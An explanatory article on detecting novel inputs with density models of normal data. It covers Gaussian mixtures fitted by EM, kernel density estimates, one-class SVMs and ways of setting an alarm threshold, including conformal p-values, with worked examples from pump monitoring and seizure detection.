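# Detecting novel inputs with a density model of normal data and a fixed threshold

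## What is a model of normal data, and why use one to find novel inputs?

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data used to build a system. A long-established statistical method is to fit a probability density to records of ordinary operation and choose a threshold before the system goes into use. The system then flags any input where the density is below the threshold. Researchers developed this method in the early 1990s to monitor machines and hospital patients, and later used the idea in work on neural networks that classify images. In this literature, "normal" means ordinary rather than Gaussian, although the models often use Gaussian distributions.

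The method is useful when normal data is plentiful and examples of failure are scarce. A machine that works well yields thousands of hours of normal records and very few records of failure. *A review of novelty detection* (2014), a survey from the University of Oxford, gives this shortage of abnormal examples as the typical reason for modelling only normal behaviour. The shortage is worse when many kinds of fault are possible. Padhraic Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (1993) describes the large ground antennas that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses to track spacecraft. Thousands of different faults can occur in such an antenna, each very unlikely, but there is a real chance that at least one will occur over a finite time. An ordinary two-class classifier learns a boundary between normal and faulty examples, so it needs a representative collection of both, and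 nobody can collect examples of a fault that no one has thought of. A model of normal data avoids this problem because it is fitted to normal examples alone.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a pump's bearing temperature during ordinary running follows a Gaussian with a mean of 60 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. Readings taken during ordinary running are the normal data. A novel input is one that does not come from the process that produced the normal data, such as a reading from a worn bearing.

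The fitted density p(x) describes how closely normal readings crowd around the value x. It is about 0.20 per degree at 60 °C and about 0.002 per degree at 66 °C. These values are not probabilities: if the engineer records temperature in units of ten degrees, the peak density becomes 2. Because densities quickly become tiny, it is convenient to work with the negative (natural) logarithm, the novelty score:

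z(x) = −log p(x)

For the pump this is z(x) = 1.61 + (x − 60)²/8. The score is 1.6 at 60 °C, 6.1 at 66 °C and 14.1 at 70 °C. The system flags an input when its score is above the threshold, κ. With κ = 6.1, it flags any reading more than about six degrees from 60 °C.

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that the system flags. At this threshold, it is 0.27%, or about one reading in 370. The detection rate is the share of novel inputs that the system flags. If a worn bearing runs at around 67 °C with the same spread, the detection rate is 69%. Lowering κ to 3.6 raises the detection rate to 93% but also raises the false-alarm rate to 4.6%.

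Researchers often compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random novel input scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the pump detector reaches 0.99 on worn bearings. An operator can't work out how many alarms to expect from the AUROC alone, since that number depends on the threshold κ. An engineer can estimate the false-alarm rate from normal data alone, but estimating the detection rate requires either novel examples or an assumption about what they look like. Much of the difficulty with the method comes from that assumption.

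### Novelties, anomalies and outliers

Researchers often use "novelty", "anomaly", "outlier" and "out-of-distribution" detection interchangeably, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes. Those who distinguish the terms do not all define them the same way.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines anomaly detection as finding any departure from a predefined normality. Novelty detection looks for new categories, and its users tend to value what they find as material for further learning, whereas users of anomaly detection suspect an error or fraud. Outlier detection has no separate training stage, because the analyst already has all the observations and picks out those that differ from the majority. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the term used for neural networks, and it dates from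 2017. OOD detection usually accompanies a classifier that must still classify familiar inputs correctly, and most work on it looks for inputs from new classes rather than familiar classes whose appearance has changed.

*Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) distinguishes anomalies, novelties and outliers differently, using horses as the normal data. A zebra is an anomaly, and a new breed of horse is a novelty. An outlier is an improbable sample from the distribution of normal data, such as a very odd-looking horse. A density threshold flags both the odd horse and the zebra if they fall where the density is low, but the alarm about the horse is false because the horse belongs to the normal data.

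### Why a classifier's confidence is no substitute

Most neural-network classifiers already produce confidences that seem usable for detecting novel inputs. The network computes a score f_k(x) for each known class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into confidences, e^f_k(x) / Σ e^f_r(x), which add up to one. Flagging inputs with low confidence would be simpler than building a second model.

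However, these confidences only compare the known classes with one another. Suppose a classifier has learned to separate normal bearings at 60 °C from overheated ones at 80 °C, both with a standard deviation of 2 °C and equally common. The boundary is at 70 °C, and confidence grows with distance from it. If the thermometer falls off and reads 20 °C, the temperature of the room, the classifier's odds in favour of "normal" are e²⁵⁰ to one, because 20 is much further from 80 than from 60. The novelty score, in contrast, is above 200, which marks the reading as very unusual for a normal bearing.

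*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common type, have this property in general. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs zero if its input sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. An input that moves outward along a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, each class score changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-growing score's lead over the others increases without limit, and the network's confidence in that class tends to 100%. This holds for almost every direction under a very mild condition on the weights. Neither rescaling the confidences nor adding an option to reject unsure cases helps.

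The theorem does not apply directly to images, because it requires inputs that can move outward without bound and pixel values are bounded. Confidence can also still be useful in practice. Yang and colleagues recount that OOD research began with the largest softmax confidence as its baseline score. But how sure a model is of its prediction is a different question from whether the input comes from the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) attributes errors that no refinement can remove to cases where the model is sure about an input from outside that distribution or unsure about one from inside it.

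Smyth ran into such a case on a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, California. A neural network classified each four-second window of sensor data as normal operation or one of three known faults. Smyth added an "unknown" state and a density model of all the familiar data, including the known faults. During a trial of about an hour, the combined system assigned some data between the eighth and tenth minutes to the unknown state, and the sensor records showed large, unexplained transients there. Without the density model, the network labelled this data as one of the known faults. In other tests, Smyth left various known faults out of the network's training, and the combined system assigned all of them to the unknown state. The density model alone was about as good at finding unknown states but significantly worse at telling the known ones apart, which is a reason to keep both. These were small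 trials on one kind of equipment, with no long-run count of false alarms.

### Bishop's argument from reliability

Christopher Bishop gave a more general justification for the density model in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). According to Bishop, neural networks were held back in industry because it was difficult to show that a trained network would keep producing reliable outputs in routine use. Inputs unlike the training data were an important potential source of error.

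The argument rests on what training does. Suppose a network y(x) learns to predict a quantity t by minimising its average squared error. With plenty of data, that average approaches

E = ∫ [y(x) − m(x)]² p(x) dx + constant

where m(x) is the mean of t at input x, and the constant is the scatter of t around that mean, which no network can remove. The density p(x) multiplies every squared mistake. Where p(x) is large, training pushes the output towards the right value. Where p(x) is close to zero, the network can be wildly wrong at almost no cost, and its output there is largely an accident of its architecture and starting weights. The density of the input is therefore a check on the output, and one that can be made without knowing the correct answer.

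Density is only a partial check, because a network may happen to extrapolate well into a region of low density, and it may do badly in a dense region if t is noisy or the network is too simple.

Bishop tried the procedure on pipelines that carry oil, water and gas together. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* describes the measurement, which aims to find the fraction of each substance without opening the pipe. Gamma rays of two energies cross the pipe along several lines, and the substances in their path determine how much is absorbed. The readings depend on how the substances are arranged as well as on their amounts, and many arrangements are possible, such as layers or gas running inside a ring of liquid. Such flows are very hard to model from physics, so neural networks learned from examples how the readings relate to the fractions.

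A network of this kind relies on its training data rather than on physical laws. If an arrangement was missing from that data, the network still returns a set of fractions, with no indication that they may be wrong. Bishop used the pipeline to study how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of the network's output, and to demonstrate the novelty score. This use is more demanding than separating two labelled groups, because the score has to be informative about the size of an error, but it is only one application.

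### From a density to a decision

A score becomes a decision only with some account of what novel inputs look like. Bishop's proposal was to assume that they spread evenly over the range of possible inputs, with a constant density c. Let π be the probability, before looking, that an input is novel. Bayes' rule then gives

P(novel | x) = πc / [πc + (1 − π) p(x)]

which exceeds one half exactly when

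p(x) < πc / (1 − π), or equivalently z(x) > κ = log[(1 − π) / (πc)]

Only p(x) varies, so the calculation reduces to a threshold on the density. If missing a novelty is worse than raising a false alarm, the designer lowers the probability of novelty needed for a flag to below one half. This lowers κ but doesn't change the form of the rule.

Smyth had used the same formula for the antenna, with a flat density over a bounded range of values. He considered choosing a density for data of unknown origin basically ill-posed, but he thought that setting thresholds directly was also problematic and that the flat density at least gave a way to derive them. Others avoided choosing such a density. Roberts and Tarassenko, in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (1994), built up a mixture of Gaussians from normal data and reused the threshold from training to flag novel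 inputs.

The uniform assumption can make the system miss many novel readings. If one pump reading in a hundred is novel and novel readings are assumed to spread evenly from 0 to 200 °C, then κ is 9.9 and the system flags only readings more than 8.1 degrees from 60 °C. It catches 28% of the readings from worn bearings at 67 °C. An engineer who knew about worn bearings could compare their density with the normal one, flag everything above 66.1 °C, and catch 67%. The uniform density does worse because it puts nearly all its probability on temperatures that a worn bearing never reaches.

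A lower κ would catch those cases but cause more false alarms. It would not help detect a sensor stuck at exactly 60 °C, because those readings have the lowest possible novelty score. The AUROC for that fault is zero, which is worse than guessing. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, explain this kind of failure with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on statistical tests. For a given false-alarm rate, the best detector thresholds the ratio of the novel density to the normal density. If the novel density is constant, this is equivalent to thresholding p(x). If it is far from constant and overlaps heavily with the normal data, the density threshold can perform arbitrarily badly.

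They propose collecting unlabelled data from operation, which mixes normal and novel inputs, and training a classifier to separate it from the known normal data. The ratio of the mixed density to the normal one is (1 − π) + π × (novel density / normal density), where π is the fraction of novel inputs in the mixture, so it increases with the ratio in the lemma. A stuck sensor would then show up as an excess of readings at 60 °C. But this method works only after many novel inputs have occurred, and a single one in a dense region still looks normal.

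"Evenly spread" also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the logarithm of a vibration's amplitude follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On the logarithmic scale, an amplitude of 0.05 has a novelty score of 5.4 and an amplitude of 7 has a score of 2.8, so the fainter vibration is more novel. On the original scale, the scores are 2.4 and 4.8, so the stronger vibration is more novel, although both densities are exactly correct. Le Lan and Dinh argue in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) that, given unlimited data and model capacity, no reversible change of representation should alter which inputs count as anomalous, a requirement that density thresholds fail. An engineer who picks a scale or a set of measurements is in effect guessing where faults will appear, and the method can work well when the guess is informed.

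*A review of novelty detection* sorts detectors into five families and places density models among the probabilistic methods. Distance-based methods score an input by how far it lies from its nearest normal neighbours or clusters. Reconstruction-based methods train a model to reproduce normal data and use its error on a new input as the score. Domain-based methods draw a boundary around the normal data without estimating the density inside it. Information-theoretic methods identify the points whose removal most changes a measure of the whole dataset, such as its entropy.

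## How does a Gaussian mixture score an input?

A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of several Gaussians. It suits normal data that fall into separate clusters, such as readings from a machine that idles for part of the day and works under load for the rest. The novelty score is still z(x) = −log p(x), where p(x) is the density of the mixture. The simplest mixture has only one component.

### One Gaussian and the Mahalanobis distance

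Most monitoring systems record several measurements at once, so an input x is a list of d numbers. A single Gaussian describes such inputs with a mean μ and a covariance matrix C, which holds the variance of each measurement and the covariance of each pair. The Mahalanobis distance D(x) uses this matrix to measure how far an input lies from the mean:

D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

With one measurement, D(x) is simply the number of standard deviations from the mean. The density and the novelty score are

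p(x) = exp(−D(x)²/2) / √((2π)^d |C|)

z(x) = D(x)²/2 + ½ log |C| + (d/2) log 2π

where |C| is the determinant of C and π is the constant 3.14, not the probability of novelty. Only D(x) changes from one input to the next, so a threshold on the density of a single Gaussian is equivalent to a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance.

The Mahalanobis distance can reveal an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose a pump's bearing temperature has a mean of 60 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, its motor current has a mean of 20 amperes and a standard deviation of 2 amperes, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 because the pump runs hotter under heavier load. A reading of 63 °C at 23 amperes has a distance of 1.5. A reading of 63 °C at 17 amperes has a distance of 6.7, although each value is only 1.5 standard deviations from its mean. Separate limits on temperature and current would miss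 that the bearing is hotter than usual while the motor is drawing less current than usual.

A single Gaussian, however, has only one peak, and its density falls steadily in every direction away from that peak. In a survey of outlier detection, Hodge and Austin (2004) write that models with a pre-selected distribution are highly accurate when the data follow that distribution, but that many datasets do not.

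### Adding more Gaussians

A mixture with M components has the density

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, C₁) + … + w_M N(x; μ_M, C_M)

where N(x; μ_j, C_j) is the Gaussian density above with its own mean and covariance, and the weights w_j are positive and add up to one. The weights have a simple interpretation. As Ting (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, explains, one can draw a sample from a mixture by picking a component with probability equal to its weight and then sampling from that Gaussian.

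For example, a mixture model of a machine with two operating modes and two measurements could have one component per mode. The components have weights 0.7 and 0.3 and means (0, 0) and (8, 0). Both have unit covariance, so within a mode each measurement has a standard deviation of 1 and the two measurements are uncorrelated.

The squared distance from the point (0.5, 0.5) to the first mean is 0.5. The second component is so far away that its contribution is negligible. The density is therefore 0.7 × e^(−0.25) / 2π = 0.087, and the novelty score is 2.44.

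The point (4, 0) is halfway between the means, at a distance of 4 from each. Its density is (0.7 + 0.3) × e^(−8) / 2π = 0.000053, which gives a score of 9.84. An alarm with an upper and a lower limit for each measurement would not flag this point, because the first measurement is within its normal range of about −2 to 10 and the second is at its mean.

A single Gaussian fitted to the same data would let it through as well. Its mean is at (2.4, 0), and its standard deviation along the first axis is 3.8, because it has to stretch over both clusters. The point (4, 0) is only 0.4 standard deviations from that mean. The scores under the two models are:

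| Input | Mixture | Single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), near the centre of the larger cluster | 2.44 | 3.42 |
| (8, 0), the centre of the smaller cluster | 3.04 | 4.26 |
| (4, 0), the gap between the clusters | 9.84 | 3.26 |

The single Gaussian gives the gap a lower novelty score than either ordinary input. A threshold low enough to flag (4, 0) would also flag about 97% of normal data, so changing the threshold cannot fix this model.

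An input's score depends on the weight and spread of the mixture's components as well as its distance from their centres. Ting uses a one-dimensional example with a weight of 0.7 on a narrow Gaussian (mean −2, standard deviation 0.5) and 0.3 on a broader one (mean 2, standard deviation 1). An input at the centre of the broad component has a score of 2.12. An input has to be almost 1.8 standard deviations from the centre of the narrow component to score as high. Normal inputs from a rare or variable operating mode therefore get higher scores than those from a common and steady one, so a single threshold for the whole mixture causes more false alarms in the rare or variable mode.

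A histogram could also represent separate clusters, but it becomes impractical when each input has many measurements. Ting points out that a grid with 100 points along each axis has 10²⁰ points in ten dimensions. A five-component mixture in ten dimensions has 329 adjustable numbers, even if every component has its own full covariance matrix.

### Fitting the mixture by expectation-maximisation

Fitting the mixture usually means choosing the weights, means and covariances that maximise the likelihood, the product of the densities of the training examples. In practice, one maximises its logarithm, the sum of log p(x_n) over the examples x₁ to x_N.

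Expectation-maximisation (EM) fits the components by alternating between two calculations. The first works out which component each example probably came from, and the second uses the result to compute each component's mean and covariance. Each calculation is easy given the other's result, but neither result is known at the start, so EM begins with a guess at the components.

The expectation step computes the responsibility of each component for each example, which is the probability that the example came from that component:

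r_nj = w_j N(x_n; μ_j, C_j) / p(x_n)

The responsibilities for each example add up to 1. In the two-cluster machine, an example at (5, 0) belongs almost entirely to the second component, while an example at (4, 0) belongs 70% to the first and 30% to the second.

The maximisation step then updates the components, with each example counting towards a component in proportion to its responsibility. Let N_j be the sum of r_nj over all examples, which is the effective number of examples in component j. The new values are

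w_j = N_j / N

μ_j = Σ_n r_nj x_n / N_j

C_j = Σ_n r_nj (x_n − μ_j)(x_n − μ_j)ᵀ / N_j

These are the usual formulas for a proportion, a mean and a covariance, but with fractional counts. The algorithm then returns to the expectation step with the new components, and stops when the likelihood barely increases.

For example, suppose the training data are the four numbers 0, 1, 7 and 8, and fitting starts with two equally weighted components with means 2 and 6 and standard deviations of 2. The responsibilities of the left component for the four numbers are 0.98, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.02. The maximisation step moves the means to 0.71 and 7.29 and shrinks the standard deviations to 1.31. After a second round, the means are 0.50 and 7.50 and the standard deviations are 0.50, and further rounds change almost nothing. The log-likelihood rises from −10.3 to −7.9 after the first round and to −5.7 after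 the second.

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it may stop at a solution that is only locally the best. If both components in this example start with the same mean and standard deviation, every responsibility is one half, so the components receive the same updates and stay identical. The result is a single Gaussian centred on 4, in the middle of the gap. Practitioners therefore run EM from several starting points and keep the best result. A poor solution matters more for novelty detection than one might expect from the likelihood alone, because a component that straddles two clusters makes inputs between them look normal.

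### When a component collapses onto one example

The best result cannot be the one with the highest likelihood, because the likelihood of a mixture has no upper limit. If one component is centred exactly on a single example and its standard deviation shrinks towards zero, the density at that example grows without bound. The other components still cover the remaining examples, so the total likelihood also grows without bound. A single Gaussian does not have this problem as long as the examples differ, because shrinking it would make the density at the other examples fall towards zero.

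With the numbers 0, 1, 7 and 8, one component can cover the first three while the other is centred on 8 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The log-likelihood is then −3.9, better than the sensible solution's −5.7, and each further tenfold reduction in the standard deviation adds another 2.3. But the fit is useless for detection because it merges 0, 1 and 7 into one broad component and gives an extremely low novelty score only to 8 and values very close to it.

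Collapse is most likely when there are many components, few examples or many measurements. A component also collapses if its examples all lie on a line or a plane, which happens easily when two sensors report the same quantity or when a coarse sensor repeats the same value. Common remedies are to set a lower limit on the variances, add a small constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix, or restart a component that has become too narrow. The designer has to choose the lower limit, and the choice affects how tightly the model fits around the normal data.

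### How many components?

The likelihood of the training data can't be used to choose the number of components, because adding a component can always raise it. A model with too few components assigns high density to the gaps between clusters and misses novel inputs there. A model with too many overfits the training sample and assigns low density to regions where normal inputs will later fall, which causes false alarms.

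The designer can choose the number of components by cross-validation. For each candidate number, the designer uses EM to fit the mixture to part of the normal data, then computes the log-likelihood of the rest. The designer repeats this over several splits and picks the number with the highest average log-likelihood. Hodge and Austin report that Bishop chose the number of components this way.

Information criteria are quicker because they require only one fit per candidate. They subtract a penalty from the training log-likelihood for each parameter in the model. The penalty is 1 under the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and half the logarithm of the number of examples under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). In ten dimensions, each additional component with a full covariance matrix adds 66 parameters, so it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 66 to be worthwhile under the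 AIC and, with 10,000 examples, by more than 304 under the BIC.

All of these methods favor mixtures that fit well where most of the data are. But a novelty threshold usually lies in the tails, where there are few examples to check the fitted density against. Two mixtures with nearly the same held-out likelihood can therefore flag different rare inputs.

### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate, also known as a Parzen window estimate, avoids the choice by using one component per example. Each of the N training examples becomes the centre of a Gaussian with weight 1/N and the same standard deviation σ in every direction:

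p(x) = (1/N) Σ_n exp(−‖x − x_n‖² / 2σ²) / (2πσ²)^(d/2)

Here ‖x − x_n‖ is the Euclidean distance between the input and the example. EM is unnecessary because the examples fix the means, leaving only σ to choose.

That choice has a large effect on the scores. With the examples 0, 1, 7 and 8 again, an input at 0.5 lies inside the left cluster and an input at 4 lies in the gap between the clusters. If σ is 1, their novelty scores are 1.7 and 6.1. If σ is 3, the scores are 2.66 and 2.69, so the input in the gap scores barely higher than the one in the cluster. If σ is 0.1, the input at 4 scores above 400, but the one at 0.5 also scores 11.8, because the density in the left cluster has split into two separate spikes.

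Maximising the training likelihood would drive σ to zero, shrinking each Gaussian onto its own training example. A common solution is to leave out each example in turn, compute its density from all the others, and choose the σ that makes these left-out densities highest overall.

The kernel estimate is flexible but takes a lot of memory and computation, because it stores every example and compares each new input with all of them. A mixture fitted by EM needs only its M components. Hodge and Austin call mixtures semi-parametric because such models are meant to combine the speed of a fixed form with the flexibility to follow the data. A kernel estimate can also use a smaller set of representative points, and one hospital monitor used 400 kernels placed this way.

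### A mixture that grows during training

With either kind of model, the designer usually decides separately how finely to model the normal data and how unusual an input must be to raise an alarm. Stephen Roberts and Lionel Tarassenko linked the two decisions in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*. Their stated aim was to minimise the number of thresholds a designer must choose by rule of thumb.

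The term "resource-allocating network" comes from Platt's *A Resource-Allocating Network for Function Interpolation* (1991). The network learns a function from examples and adds a unit whenever it receives an unusual pattern. Each unit responds only to a small region of the input space, so the network can add one for an unfamiliar region without relearning everything else. It does not need to be trained on the same examples repeatedly.

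Roberts and Tarassenko used a Gaussian mixture that grows during training. As Hodge and Austin describe it, the algorithm finds the component that best represents each new training example, and adds a new component if the example is further than a threshold distance from that one. The spread of the data determines the width of each component, and the algorithm sets the threshold distance during training. The final threshold distance becomes the novelty threshold, so an input during operation is novel if it would have required a new component during training.

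Using the same threshold to add components during training and to detect novel inputs afterwards means the designer does not have to pick a separate, arbitrary alarm level. It also makes the two decisions consistent. If a training example is far enough from the existing components to count as novel, the model does not yet represent normal data adequately at that point, so training adds a component there. The same rule determines the number of components, so the designer does not have to fix it in advance.

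Someone still has to choose the measurements and the rule that sets the threshold. Because the same threshold distance determines both the number of components and the boundary, the designer can't adjust them separately. A shorter distance gives more components and a tighter boundary. The rule doesn't tie the distance to a particular false-alarm rate, so an operator who can tolerate one false alarm a day would still have to check the result on normal data.

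A threshold on distance also differs slightly from a threshold on density, because distance doesn't depend on the cluster weights. In the two-cluster machine, a density threshold that puts the boundary 3.1 standard deviations from the centre of the larger cluster puts it only 2.8 from the centre of the smaller one. A distance threshold uses the same limit for both operating modes, which may be preferable if the rarer mode is just as legitimate.

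A growing mixture is also vulnerable to errors in its training data. Suppose a loose electrode produces one wild reading in a recording assumed to be normal. The reading is far from every existing component, so it gets its own, and similar readings will pass as normal. In a mixture fitted by EM, a component for one reading among thousands would have a tiny weight, which raises the novelty score of nearby readings unless the component has collapsed.

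Roberts and Tarassenko found that the method could provide robust decision boundaries on a sample problem in medical signal processing, and then applied it to detecting epileptic seizures within a data record. Hodge and Austin identify the signals as electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Seizures suit the approach because they are rare and the hours between them provide plenty of normal data. But success within one record doesn't show how often the method would miss seizures or raise false alarms in other patients.

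### Drawing a boundary without a density

Estimating the density everywhere may be unnecessary if it is only used to decide which side of a threshold an input falls on. The one-class support vector machine (SVM), which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues introduced in the late 1990s, learns only the boundary. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025) gives this explicit boundary and the lack of strong assumptions about the distribution as the main attractions of such methods.

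The method first maps each input x to a point Φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions. The designer specifies this map indirectly through a kernel k(x, y), which measures how similar two inputs are. With the common Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), every input lands at distance 1 from the origin, and similar inputs land close together. The SVM then looks for a flat surface, or hyperplane, that separates most of the normal data from the origin and is as far from the origin as possible. It does so by minimising

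½‖v‖² − ρ + (1/νN) Σ_n ξ_n, subject to v·Φ(x_n) ≥ ρ − ξ_n and ξ_n ≥ 0

Here v sets the direction of the hyperplane and ρ sets its offset. The slack ξ_n is positive for a training example on the wrong side of the hyperplane, and the designer chooses ν, between 0 and 1, to control the penalty on such examples. With enough data, ν is approximately the fraction of normal examples outside the boundary, so it acts as a target false-alarm rate, but changing it requires retraining the model.

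In terms of the original inputs, the SVM accepts x as normal when

Σ_n α_n k(x_n, x) ≥ ρ

where training determines the weights α_n. This closely resembles a threshold on a kernel density estimate. In fact, if ν is 1, all the weights are equal and the sum is proportional to such an estimate. For smaller ν, most of the weights are usually zero, and only the remaining examples, called support vectors, need to be stored. Hodge and Austin note that these often make up less than 10% of the training set. The sum is then no longer an estimate of the density, so one cannot put it into Bayes' rule to obtain a probability of novelty. The designer also still has to choose γ, which equals 1/(2σ²) for a kernel of width σ. A large γ therefore acts like a small σ and gives a boundary that clings to individual examples.

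In *One-Class Novelty Detection for Seizure Analysis from Intracranial EEG* (2006), Gardner, Krieger and colleagues compared this method with a single Gaussian. They used recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of five patients with epilepsy, and selected 29 fifteen-minute segments with a seizure and 41 without. For each one-second window, they computed the logarithms of three measures of signal energy. Both detectors learned only from seizure-free data, and their boundaries excluded 10% of it. The Gaussian detector flagged windows with a large Mahalanobis distance. Because one window in ten would be flagged even without a seizure, the researchers raised an alarm only when the share of flagged windows among the latest 20 had risen significantly.

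The SVM detected 97.1% of seizures with 1.56 false alarms per hour, while the Gaussian detected 95.8% with 1.96. Gardner and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the data. In the patient whose measurements they examined, the distributions were highly skewed and possibly had two peaks, which violates the assumption of a single Gaussian. The SVM's boundary also enclosed about 16% less volume while accepting the same share of normal data, which leaves less room for seizures to be misclassified as normal.

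However, the advantage is based on few events. Over roughly ten hours of seizure-free recordings, the false-alarm rates correspond to 16 alarms for the SVM and 20 for the Gaussian, and one patient accounted for ten of each detector's alarms. Gardner and colleagues did not test a Gaussian mixture, which can also represent skewed or two-peaked data.

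## How is the threshold set before deployment?

A density model ranks inputs from ordinary to unusual, but someone still has to choose the threshold density below which an input raises an alarm. A round number such as p(x) = 0.001 means nothing by itself because a density, unlike a probability, depends on the units of x. If the engineer records the pump's bearing temperature in thousandths of a degree, the density peaks at 0.0002, so a threshold of 0.001 flags every reading.

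The share of normal inputs that a given threshold flags also depends on the number of measurements in each input. If the measurements are independent and Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 1, a density threshold of 0.001 flags 0.05% of normal inputs with one measurement, 0.6% with two, 46% with five and all of them with ten.

Designers therefore usually choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, α, and look for the threshold κ that produces it. This is easier than estimating the density itself. Hyndman and Frazier (2026) point out in *Anomaly detection using surprisals* that the novelty score is a single number however many measurements an input has, so the designer only needs to know how often normal inputs get high scores. The rules below estimate that frequency in different ways, all for a single reading. The alarms that build up over months of monitoring are a separate problem.

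### The highest score in the training data

The simplest rule sets the threshold κ to the highest novelty score in the training data. The system then flags any input less probable than everything the designer has already accepted as normal.

Setting the threshold at the highest training score implies a false-alarm rate that depends on the amount of data. If training scores behaved like the scores of new normal inputs, a new normal input would exceed the highest of N training scores with probability 1/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 inputs is equally likely to have the highest score. That is 2% with 49 examples and 0.01% with 9,999. Collecting more normal data therefore loosens the boundary, whether or not the designer wants fewer false alarms.

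In the two-cluster machine, the clusters are centred on (0, 0) and (8, 0). The point (4, 0), in the gap between them, scores 9.84, and about 0.07% of normal readings score higher. With 1,000 training examples, there is a 49% chance that at least one scores above 9.84, in which case the system accepts (4, 0) as normal. With 10,000 examples, this is almost certain to happen.

The rule is also fragile, since κ depends on a single example. Suppose a loose cable produces one reading six standard deviations from the centre of the larger cluster, on the side away from the smaller one, and nobody removes it. Its score under the correct density is 20.2, which becomes the threshold for every input.

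### A contour that leaves out a chosen share

A fitted density implies a false-alarm rate for every threshold, so the designer can choose κ to leave a probability of α outside the contour p(x) = e^(−κ). The area inside the contour is a highest density region, the smallest region that contains that share of normal data. O'Neill (2022) describes finding one as a search for the density level that gives a specified coverage.

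If the density model is a single Gaussian, the threshold can be calculated exactly. For normal inputs with d measurements, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. A false-alarm rate of 1% corresponds to a threshold distance of 2.58 for one measurement, 3.03 for two and 4.82 for ten. Using the threshold of 3.03 with ten measurements would flag 51% of normal inputs.

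The two-cluster machine also has a simple formula, because its clusters hardly overlap. At a distance r from the centre of a cluster with weight w, the density is w e^(−r²/2) / 2π, and a share e^(−r²/2) of the cluster's readings lies further out. Where the density has fallen to k, that share is 2πk/w. Multiplying by w gives the cluster's contribution to the false-alarm rate, 2πk, which doesn't depend on the weight. For two clusters,

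false-alarm rate = 4πk = 4πe^(−κ)

A rate of 1% requires k to be about 0.0008, so κ is about 7.14. The point (4, 0) scores 9.84, which is above κ, so the system flags it.

Each cluster contributes half of the false alarms, although the larger one supplies 70% of the readings. The false-alarm rate is therefore 0.7% in the common operating mode and 1.7% in the rare one. On days when the system runs mostly in the rare mode, an operator will get more alarms than the overall rate suggests.

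Mixtures with overlapping components have no formula for the threshold κ, but they are easy to sample from. The designer draws, say, 100,000 inputs from the fitted mixture, computes their scores, and sets κ so that 1,000 of the scores lie above it.

Both the formulas and the sampling assume that the fitted density is accurate far from the centre, where there is little data to check it. If the normal data follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavy tails, and the designer fits a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gives 2.2%. One meant to give 0.1% gives almost 1%, so the relative error grows as the target gets stricter.

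Hyndman and Frazier tested this kind of mismatch on sets of 1,000 simulated values. When they used a standard Gaussian to compute both the scores and the tail probabilities of heavy-tailed data, the probabilities were far too small. When they kept the Gaussian scores but estimated each probability by counting how many observed scores were at least as high, the results were close to the true probabilities. Counting relies only on the order of the scores, which can still be roughly right when the density is poor.

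### Counting scores on held-out normal data

The most common way to use such counts is to set aside some normal data as a calibration set. The designer fits the density to the rest, computes the novelty scores of the n calibration examples, and compares each new input with them. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the standard formula for the result, called a conformal p-value:

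p-value of x = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as z(x)) / (n + 1)

The system flags an input x if its p-value is at most α. The p-value measures how unusual x's score would be for a normal input, and is different from the density p(x).

The guarantee follows from a symmetry argument. Suppose the new input is normal and exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that reordering all n + 1 of them would not change their joint probability. Ignoring ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If it is the j-th highest, the p-value is j/(n + 1). At most α(n + 1) places give a p-value of α or less, so the probability of such a p-value is at most α. Ties can only make the p-value larger, so the bound still holds.

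The argument holds even if the density model is incorrect. A bad model has the same false-alarm rate as a good one but detects fewer novel inputs.

The rule is equivalent to a fixed threshold κ, which the designer can compute before deployment. Let ℓ be α(n + 1), rounded down. Then κ is the ℓ-th highest calibration score. With α = 1%, κ is the tenth highest score if there are 999 calibration examples, and the highest if there are 99. With fewer than 99, the p-value can never be as low as 1%, so the system would never raise an alarm.

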